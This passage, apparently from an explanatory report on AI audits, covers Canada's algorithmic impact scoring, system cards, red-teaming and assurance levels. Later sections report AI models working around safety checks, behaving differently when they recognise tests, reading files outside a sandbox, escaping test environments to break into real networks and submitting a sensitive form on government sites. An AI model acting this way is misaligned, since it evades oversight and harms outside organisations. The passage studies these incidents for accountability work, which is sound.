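The evidence for this method is still thin. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. The predicted curves fitted well for models of different sizes, but the researchers did not vary the amount of data, so that half of the law rests on theory and earlier studies of large models. They also found that several sets of constants fitted the same results. They call their method conservative because the models an auditor finds in practice are never better than the true frontier.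 Yet they suggest that an auditor might pick a curve below all the observed points, which would make the company's model look worse. For now, the method is better suited to deciding whether a full search is worth doing than to establishing whether an alternative exists.

### The decision to release

The hiring tool is small enough to retrain, and the engineers choose the model with the 4-point gap. On 1,800 applications that they kept out of the search, it selects 376 of 1,000 men and 264 of 800 women. The gap is now 4.6 points, slightly larger than before, as one would expect if chance had made it look a little smaller during the search. The impact ratio is 0.88, which meets the target. But z is about 2.0, so there is probably still a real difference between the selection rates for men and women.

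The auditors repeat the test with paired résumés and find that a career gap now rarely changes the ranking, so they reduce the occurrence score to 2. They also reduce the detectability score to 2, because the company will repeat the test every month. The severity score remains 8, because the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant is the same as before. The risk priority number falls from 384 to 32.

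SMACTR does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define how much risk they will tolerate, and they hope that people working on AI ethics will develop something similar. In the first of their two invented examples, the photo booth company could retrain its smile detector on more varied faces, let customers switch the feature on for themselves, and release it. In the second, a client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a mistake could leave a child in danger or break up a family. They suggest that this company might delay or cancel the project.

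The auditors collect everything in a design history file, including the models the engineers rejected and the reasons for each choice. They also write a summary for management. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share the company's interests and have difficulty staying independent. Management makes the final decision, and the framework doesn't require it to follow the auditors' advice.

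## How is an impact assessment carried out?

The auditors in the previous example had a finished tool and 1,800 past applications to test it on, but people who write an impact assessment usually have neither. Suppose a Canadian federal department is considering using the same hiring tool to shortlist applicants for office jobs. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of how organisations carry out impact assessments, lists four recurring steps: starting the assessment, gathering information about the system, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing and testing ways to manage the risks. Organisations often repeat these steps later, for example when they change the system.

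### Five instruments, and whom they bind

Canada is a useful example because its government publishes both the questions and the scoring rules. Federal departments that fully or partly automate decisions must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the management of federal departments.

Other instruments are quite different. Microsoft's template is a form for the company's own product teams. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on how to carry out and document an assessment. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, covers risk management as a whole, including impacts. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes a legal duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using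 it.

| Instrument | What the assessor writes or scores | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Answers to 106 questions, which produce a score and one of four impact levels | Federal departments |
| Microsoft's template | For each intended use, the people affected, the benefits and harms to them, and planned measures; no overall score | Microsoft's product teams, through company policy |
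| ISO/IEC 42005 | A record of the system, its data, the people affected, and foreseeable benefits, harms, failures and misuse, rated on a scale the organisation chooses | Nobody |
| NIST framework | No set form; organisations record the context of use and the likelihood and size of each impact, then decide whether to go ahead | Nobody |
| Article 27 | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who is affected; the risks to them; human oversight; what happens if a risk materialises | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems |

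The voluntary instruments can still matter commercially. ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard, requires impact assessments from companies that want certification.

The two compulsory instruments apply to deployers. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems take effect, a city government that uses the hiring tool will have to assess it under Article 27, but a supermarket chain generally won't. Neither instrument requires the tool's developer to write the assessment, but the deployer can hardly complete one without the developer's help. Article 27 also allows the deployer to rely on an assessment the developer has already done. Dutch government bodies tried out a separate fundamental rights assessment on 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities.

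### From the trigger to the list of harms

An impact assessment's trigger is the rule that determines which systems must be assessed. Canada's trigger is broad and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an official makes the final decision. A department that uses software to shortlist job applicants therefore can't avoid the assessment by having a recruiter approve each shortlist. Narrower triggers are easier to evade. *Assembling Accountability*, a Data & Society study of impact assessments in fields from city planning to human rights, warns that organisations will change their activities to fit any exemptions in the law.

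Timing is harder to get right, because a department won't know what the system will do if it starts too early and can't change much if it starts too late. Canada requires departments to complete the questionnaire twice, at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, with the questions worded to suit each stage. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department says at the design stage whether it will test the system on people of different ages, races and abilities, and before launch whether it has done so and what differences it found.

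The department begins by describing the tool and explaining why it wants it. It must say whether it considered a process without automation and what would happen if it did not use the system. It also states who built the tool, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, and whether it will keep learning while in use. Microsoft's teams have to describe each intended use separately. This is sensible because a model that ranks job applicants could also be used to rank existing employees for redundancy, which would affect different people and have much worse consequences for them.

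The next step is to list the people the tool affects, starting with applicants but including the recruiters whose work it changes. Canada's questions cover changes to staff roles, barriers for people with disabilities, groups the department should not apply the system to, and groups who will suffer the most. Microsoft's template has a row for each stakeholder group, with benefits and harms side by side. For the hiring tool, this would show that most benefits go to the employer and most harms to applicants.

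For each group, the assessors then ask what harm the system could do if it fails and what harm it could do if it works. Data & Society calls this the "specification dilemma" and illustrates it with face recognition. An inaccurate system leads to wrongful arrests, but even an accurate one may discourage people from attending a protest. In the hiring case, the department would have to say whether any input could be a proxy for a protected characteristic. The number of months since an applicant's last job is an obvious candidate.

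### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's assessors rate many impacts on a four-step scale, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They give separate ratings for effects on people's rights, their equality and dignity, their health, their economic interests, and the environment. They also say how long the effects of a decision could last and how easily the department could reverse them. Most of the other questions are also multiple choice, and the Secretariat gives more weight to the answers it considers riskier.

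The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The last column below gives invented scores for the department's hiring project.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Hiring project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |

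Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern what the department is doing to manage the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points. The other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as keeping a log of every decision or giving applicants a way to challenge one. The Secretariat's rule for combining the two scores is:

current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum

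current score = 0.85 × raw score, if it is 80% or more

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or above.

The hiring project's raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. The department gets no deduction unless it earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which means 62. The deduction would lower the score to 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, and move the project to Level II.

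The level determines what the department has to do. The government amended the underlying directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains these requirements, among others:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
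| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
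| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Level III, a human has to make the final decision about every applicant. At Level II, the tool could reject people by itself, although staff would check its overall quality and could override it. In this example, a single mitigation point determines which of the two levels applies. The deduction can lower the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary, at roughly 26–29%, 51–59% or 76–88% of the maximum. Outside those ranges, better safeguards don't lower the level, though a department may want them for other reasons.

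The treatment of missing information is more worrying. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it makes a project look safer when the department can't answer questions about risk. Suppose the developer won't explain how its model works, and the department cannot answer questions that would have added 12 points. The raw score falls from 96 to 84, or just under 50%, and the project reaches Level II with no safeguards at all. The 2025 questions reduce the problem slightly by letting a department say that it is "unsure" whether its data are biased or representative, as long as it explains why.

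### Sign-off, publication and review

Outside reviewers are the main check on a department's answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to first confirm the impact level by comparing the answers with the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, which might take one to three months. They do not have to rerun the system, and their review depends heavily on the documents they receive. In the government's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, for example, data scientists from the foreign ministry worked from documents supplied by the immigration department.

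Level I projects are exempt from this check, even though a score low enough to exempt a project is the one that most needs checking. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials prioritise their work on claims reports a raw score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, so it needed no outside review and no notice to the people affected. This may well be the right result for a system that only orders a queue, but it rests on the department's own answers. The score also may not be directly comparable with newer ones, because Canada has changed its criteria and scoring over time, as World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out.

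After a senior official approves the project, the department publishes the final assessment on a government website in English and French. It also publishes the outside review, or a summary if the full text would reveal confidential information. The department can reject the reviewers' recommendations, and the guide encourages it to publish its response. Officials must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does.

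Much less becomes public under other instruments. Under Article 27, deployers send their results to a regulator. Microsoft's teams submit the completed template to reviewers inside the company and don't have to show it to anyone outside. Projects that could seriously affect someone's life chances, safety or human rights go to a specialist team.

### What gives an assessment force

Data & Society identifies ten components that every kind of impact assessment has in some form. They are a source of legitimacy, such as a law; an actor who must answer for the project and a forum that judges it; an event that triggers the assessment; a time frame; public access; public consultation; a method; assessors; a definition of impacts; and a way of linking those impacts to harms and redress. A company can use the list to find gaps in its process. Most corporate templates have a method and a trigger, but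 many lack an outside forum, public access and redress. These three largely determine whether an assessment can lead to changes the company doesn't want.

The most important part of an impact assessment is the forum, which Data & Society's definition of accountability describes as a body that can question an actor about its conduct, pass judgement and impose consequences. By that definition, a company that voluntarily assesses itself is not accountable, however good its work, because it is both actor and forum. Canada's process is partly open to this criticism because departments must persuade the Treasury Board only at Level IV, while their own officials give approval at lower levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* included a section on consequences under the Financial Administration Act for departments that ignored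 the directive. The 2024 draft omits that section, although the Act remains in force.

Strong outside scrutiny can partly make up for an assessor's conflict of interest. In 2014, the energy company Anadarko wanted to drill gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired the consultants who assessed the environmental effects, which gave them a reason to please it. But the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, decided whether to grant the permit, published the assessment and invited public comment. The consultants also had to compare the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. A product team that fills in its own template faces no such scrutiny unless its employer arranges it.

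Publishing an assessment lets outsiders challenge it. Selbst's aim of teaching regulators and the public also depends on publication. Data & Society expects companies to withhold unflattering assessments when they are allowed to, as they are with European data protection assessments. Published assessments can still tell an ordinary reader very little, as is the case with many of the privacy assessments that US agencies publish.

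Redress is the help or compensation available to people whom the system harms anyway. In environmental law, an inadequate assessment can itself be grounds for a lawsuit, and opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline won a ruling on that basis. Such cases have also gradually clarified what an adequate assessment must contain. Canada's directive is more modest and gives rejected applicants information on how to challenge the decision, while an internal company template gives them no rights.

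### Do the forms measure the harms people suffer?

The main objection to impact assessments is that an impact, which is whatever the assessors have decided to measure, can differ from the harm a person suffers. In Data & Society's example, unequal error rates in a hiring algorithm are an impact, and unfairly losing the chance of a job is the harm. The hiring tool could have equal error rates and still reject a good applicant because she spent a year caring for her mother.

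Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar is the clearest case. More than half a million Rohingya people had fled the country, and Facebook faced growing criticism over violence organised and encouraged on its platform. In 2018 it hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, whose staff visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people. Their report described effects on abstract rights such as security, privacy and an adequate standard of living, but did not use the word "refugee" or acknowledge the genocide. The consultancy used a standard method for human rights assessments, which suggests that its own carelessness was not the only problem.

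Numerical scores also distort assessments. In 2016, consultants assessing a proposed property development for Menlo Park, California, converted its effects on schools, street safety and jobs into a single measure, the effect on the city's budget. Canada's scoring gives slightly more weight to questions about data, which can add up to 55 points, than to questions about impact, which can add up to 52. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points. That is 36% of the total, which would put it at Level II and allow it to make decisions without a human. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the calculation shows that severe effects on people are not enough to put a system at a high level.

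Political choices also affect what assessors look for. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A company that takes its list of impacts from the framework might then stop looking for harms in these areas, even though the harms would be the same.

Data & Society does not conclude that assessors should stop defining impacts. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare projects or say who is responsible for a problem. Environmental assessors now consider river sediment, archaeological sites, traffic and whether a community has already had more than its share of pollution, largely because legislators, courts and researchers kept widening the definition after 1970. Letting whoever writes the form choose the impacts is therefore a serious weakness mainly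 when the people affected cannot get them changed.

### What consultation has achieved

Consultation is the usual remedy, and it has sometimes worked. Data & Society notes that public objections about the effect on the view can determine where a developer puts individual wind turbines. Consultation has probably also influenced Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (DADM). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records 20 submissions on the directive. Stakeholders' requests included integrating human rights into future versions. The draft from the next review added human rights to what departments must test for and monitor, though the submissions may not have been the cause.

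Residents can also point out harms that a technical test would miss. San José, in California, ran a pilot in which companies used street images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. A local advocacy group called the pilot dystopian. The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society on an assessment through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and inform its scope, according to the institute's report *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Testing how accurately the software recognises tents would not have revealed the group's objection, because greater accuracy makes the problem worse.

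Such influence is far from guaranteed. Where privacy rules require consultation but don't specify its purpose, organisations may do little more than notify people. Taking part is also work, usually unpaid, and those with the most to lose may lack the time or not know that the system exists. Reaching the people affected is particularly difficult with hiring software, because future applicants don't yet know that they will apply, whereas the owner of a power station can invite its neighbours to a meeting. The department could instead consult disability groups, unions and recent applicants, and pay them for their time.

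Canada's scoring gives a department little reason to consult outsiders. The consultation questions, which also cover conversations with the department's own lawyers and data specialists, are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 points, or 87%, and take the full 15% off its raw score, though it would have to explain why it had not consulted the people most affected.

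## How are general-purpose AI models assessed?

The auditors of the hiring tool knew what job it did, who would use it and what counted as a mistake, and 1,800 past applications gave them a fair idea of future ones. Nobody has this information about the general-purpose models behind chatbots, whose uses are too varied for any sample of tasks to represent them all. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists some early uses of Anthropic's latest Claude models. Before their release, the models helped engineers move software to new systems, designed three electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. An employer could also ask them to rank job applicants.

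The worst harms may also be too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but over 10 million conversations the model will do it about 100 times. As a rule of thumb, if n random trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, that limit is 3 in 10,000. That would be acceptable for a hiring tool, but not if a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon.

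Models also change quickly. Anthropic published reports on new models on June 9, September 1 and September 22, 2026, and released another on November 9. Between releases, a developer can change a model's behavior by altering the instructions, filters or tools around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

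### Capability evaluations

Because general-purpose models have an open-ended range of uses, frontier developers pick a few severe dangers and test for each. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if someone wanted it to, regardless of how people normally use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, described the usual process in a 2025 report on outside assessments. The developer's safety framework sets a threshold for each danger, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

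To design such a test, experts work out which step of the dangerous task stops most people from completing it. If that step is practical laboratory work, the questions should cover it, because a model could give accurate information about pathogens and still be of little use to an attacker. Testers often use a version of the model without safety training, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

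A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a specially protected browser and operating system, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on September 3.

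### Adversarial testing and tests of safeguards

Adversarial testers, who try to make a model misbehave, may be the developer's employees, specialists from outside firms or workers recruited through online platforms. They rephrase requests that the model has refused, approach a forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, or look for situations that the developer's rules don't clearly cover. The Frontier Model Forum recommends including experts in the relevant danger, because a chemist, for example, can ask questions that a general tester would not think of.

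People who are looking for failures can find ones that random sampling would almost certainly miss. But as with the paired résumés in the hiring audit, the results are weak evidence of how often a failure happens in normal use. A test that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' skill and the time they had. The Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous methods of attack may be discovered only after release, when far more people are looking for them.

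Developers test a model's safeguards separately from the model itself. One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that scans requests and answers and blocks those that break the developer's rules. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards because anyone can use it. Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the model can do and Fable to find out what an ordinary user could get it to do.

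A classifier can mistakenly let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to block some harmless cybersecurity requests to stop more of the dangerous ones. A security researcher might reasonably object to this choice, so a report on a safeguard should give both error rates.

### What one system card contains

Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a technical report on how they built a model, what they tested, what they found and which protections they added. Some also publish risk reports, which cover several models and set out an argument about the overall danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. This structure lets critics challenge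 a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted to know | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | How much could the model help someone make one? | It could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
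| AI research | Could it do the work of Anthropic's researchers? | No, it was well below their level |
| Cybersecurity | How capable is it, and do Fable's safeguards hold? | It was the most capable model Anthropic had released; testers found no way round the safeguards that Anthropic rated critical |
| Harmful requests | Does it respond appropriately? | It gave bad answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
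| Influence campaigns | Could it run one by itself? | Inconclusive |
| Misaligned behaviour | Does it ignore limits or mislead people? | It did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5; it was less honest under pressure than recent models |

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, separately tested the model's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. External testers also examined the cybersecurity safeguards and how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. One external partner saw the model read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

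The card accompanies a product launch but includes unfavorable findings. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It also reports that, in its own use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A rate that low can still mean many cases, since 0.01% of 10 million outputs is 1,000.

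However, the documentation has important gaps. Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. It does not name the datasets or give their sizes, so a reader learns much less than from the datasheet for the hiring tool. The chapter on bias covers political even-handedness, a standard set of questions about stereotypes, and elections, but has no section on ranking job applicants. An employer who wanted to use the model for hiring would need to measure selection rates itself, with its own instructions and applicants.

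System cards can also contain errors. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the June card two days after publishing it, partly because some charts had the wrong model's name on them. Outsiders can assess the cards as documents even when they can't test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, compares the June card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

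### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of outside assessors into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation involves checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, especially when a score was surprising or close to a threshold. This can reveal coding errors or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the result, but assessors need the exact test materials and almost the same version of the model. They may instead review the design of the tests, which uncovers badly chosen questions but not errors in how the tests were run. A third option is to examine how the developer reasoned from the results to its decision to release the model. Common faults in this reasoning include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and leaving out unfavourable results. Assessors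 who see only documents can't tell whether the protections work as described.

Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well a model can do research unaided, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, specialises in detecting models that secretly work against their instructions. If two groups using different methods reach the same conclusion, that conclusion is less likely to result from one badly designed test.

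Supplementation means that outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra staff. A biologist might help design a test for the developer's own use. This is useful but isn't an audit, because the biologist does not judge the model or the company against a standard. A developer that says it "worked with external experts" may mean any of the three, so it is worth asking which.

The Forum, which represents the companies that would be audited, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, to protect trade secrets and prevent leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends much deeper access and other ways to protect secrets, such as having auditors work on the company's premises. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, an institute that advocates independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute,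 calls for independent safety audits*). The concern about leaks is reasonable, but it is hard to define the minimum when auditors don't know in advance where the problems are.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

A model assessment can be correct and still give a false impression of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes several ways this can happen. Auditors may examine the company's best-known product while a more dangerous model runs only inside the company. They may find that the public service is secure when the files containing the model are not, so that someone who stole the files could run the model without safeguards. Or they may find each component safe but miss what happens when the company connects them. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions together.

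An auditor who has only the finished model cannot discover some problems in how the company developed it. For example, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that in April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including some on which a model could get a high score by cheating. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

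Auditors can also review whether a company follows its own safety framework. For a decision such as the release of a model, they read the checklists, test results and records of disagreements, interview the people involved, and compare what happened with what the framework requires. The Illinois bill on frontier developers requires a yearly review of this kind. One weakness is that the company writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic's August risk report lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, but auditors who check only compliance with the current version would miss a company that weakened a rule just before it would have broken it.

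### Assurance levels

How much an audit can establish depends on how much access the auditors have. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring a different degree of access. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
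| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of important systems; samples of training and testing records; safety documents; staff in many departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
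| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, and a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is unsafe.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's own account of how it works. They could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can carry out new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than concluding that it can't. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, which would catch careless work and selective reporting of good results. At AAL-3, they can also account for the company's computing power, which makes it difficult to hide a large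 training run. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that the company or country is trying to deceive them, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, with investment. The other two levels need technology that doesn't exist yet, and the paper's most optimistic dates for them are early and late 2027.

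### Tests may not measure what they claim to

Even an auditor with full access can choose a test that doesn't measure the intended ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of exercises in which a model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. A high score may show that the model is good at real attacks, or only at this type of puzzle.

This problem affected the September system card. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. Both criticisms are fair, but they leave open whether the model reached the threshold, and a company has an incentive to look harder for flaws in tests that its models fail. Such judgements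 would be easier to trust if companies stated beforehand what would make a test invalid, as Bogen recommends doing for acceptable results.

### Models may recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) described the risk of similar deception in AI safety evaluations as the "Volkswagen problem". An AI model, however, might behave differently in tests even if nobody at the company intended it to.

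Anthropic checks whether a model recognises that it is being tested by examining its internal activity during test scenarios. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it found signs in 43% of test transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. If the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, the safety results are too optimistic, but nobody can correct them without knowing by how much. A developer could measure the change by running the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test.

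OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. According to the change log, finding no failures of a given kind in OpenAI's tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Tests can cause harm

A model can also become less careful when it believes it is being tested, as several incidents in 2026 showed. Developers test how dangerous a model is at hacking by running it with reduced safeguards, giving it difficult targets and repeating the exercise many times. If the test environment is not properly closed off, the model may attack real systems.

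In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only internally, which a system card for a public product would not have covered. OpenAI also found that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not understand its significance. An audit of how the company dealt with warnings might have caught this.

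OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests built by one of its partners. The models' instructions described the partner's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted evidence of real systems as consistent with being in a simulation.

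The search also showed that records on this scale are hard to check. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

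Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and used more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. Campus Technology reported that OpenAI also paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI commissioned outside security advisers. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

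Anthropic temporarily stopped its cybersecurity tests and installed a monitor that can block a model's actions as they happen. It now asks partners who run such tests to keep the tests off the internet by default, check the environment before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved and tell the model exactly what it may do. Anthropic had spent months improving its security before July, but it wrote that this work had missed "evaluations", especially those that partners ran.

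In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, this time from ordinary tasks as well as tests. Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one example, it submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company notified each agency. The company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. Testing offline is safer but less realistic, because many customers use these models online. To find out how a model behaves online, developers will need convincing imitations of the internet or closely supervised access to the real one.

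## Do audits and assessments prevent damaging failures?

An audit prevents harm only if it finds a fault, someone changes the system because of the finding, and fewer people then suffer harm than otherwise would have.

Auditors found that the hiring tool penalised career gaps, and the engineers changed the model. This is evidence that the audit helped only if the engineers wouldn't have made the change anyway. Even then, if recruiters notice the gaps and reject the same applicants by hand, the tool's impact ratio has improved but the applicants are no better off. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the audit, so they have to estimate it, for example from a similar system that wasn't audited.

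Most published work only identifies faults. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. It sorted them by the algorithm's main problem, which was distortion in 29 audits (for example, a search engine favouring some news outlets) and discrimination in 21.

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues also looked for the consequences of audits. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, including some about auditing as a practice, and examined work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Although they counted even press coverage as an impact, they found that the impact of academic audits was often unclear, as was the impact of most of the work by three consultancies that developers hire.

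Journalists and campaigners achieved more concrete results than academics. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. But the comparison favours journalists and campaigners, because Birhane and colleagues compared a broad sample of academic papers with a few organisations, some of which they chose for their prominence.

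### Naming companies in public

The best-known attempt to measure an audit's effect concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent each company the results in December 2017 without naming the other two, then published them with all three names in February 2018.

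Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
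| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
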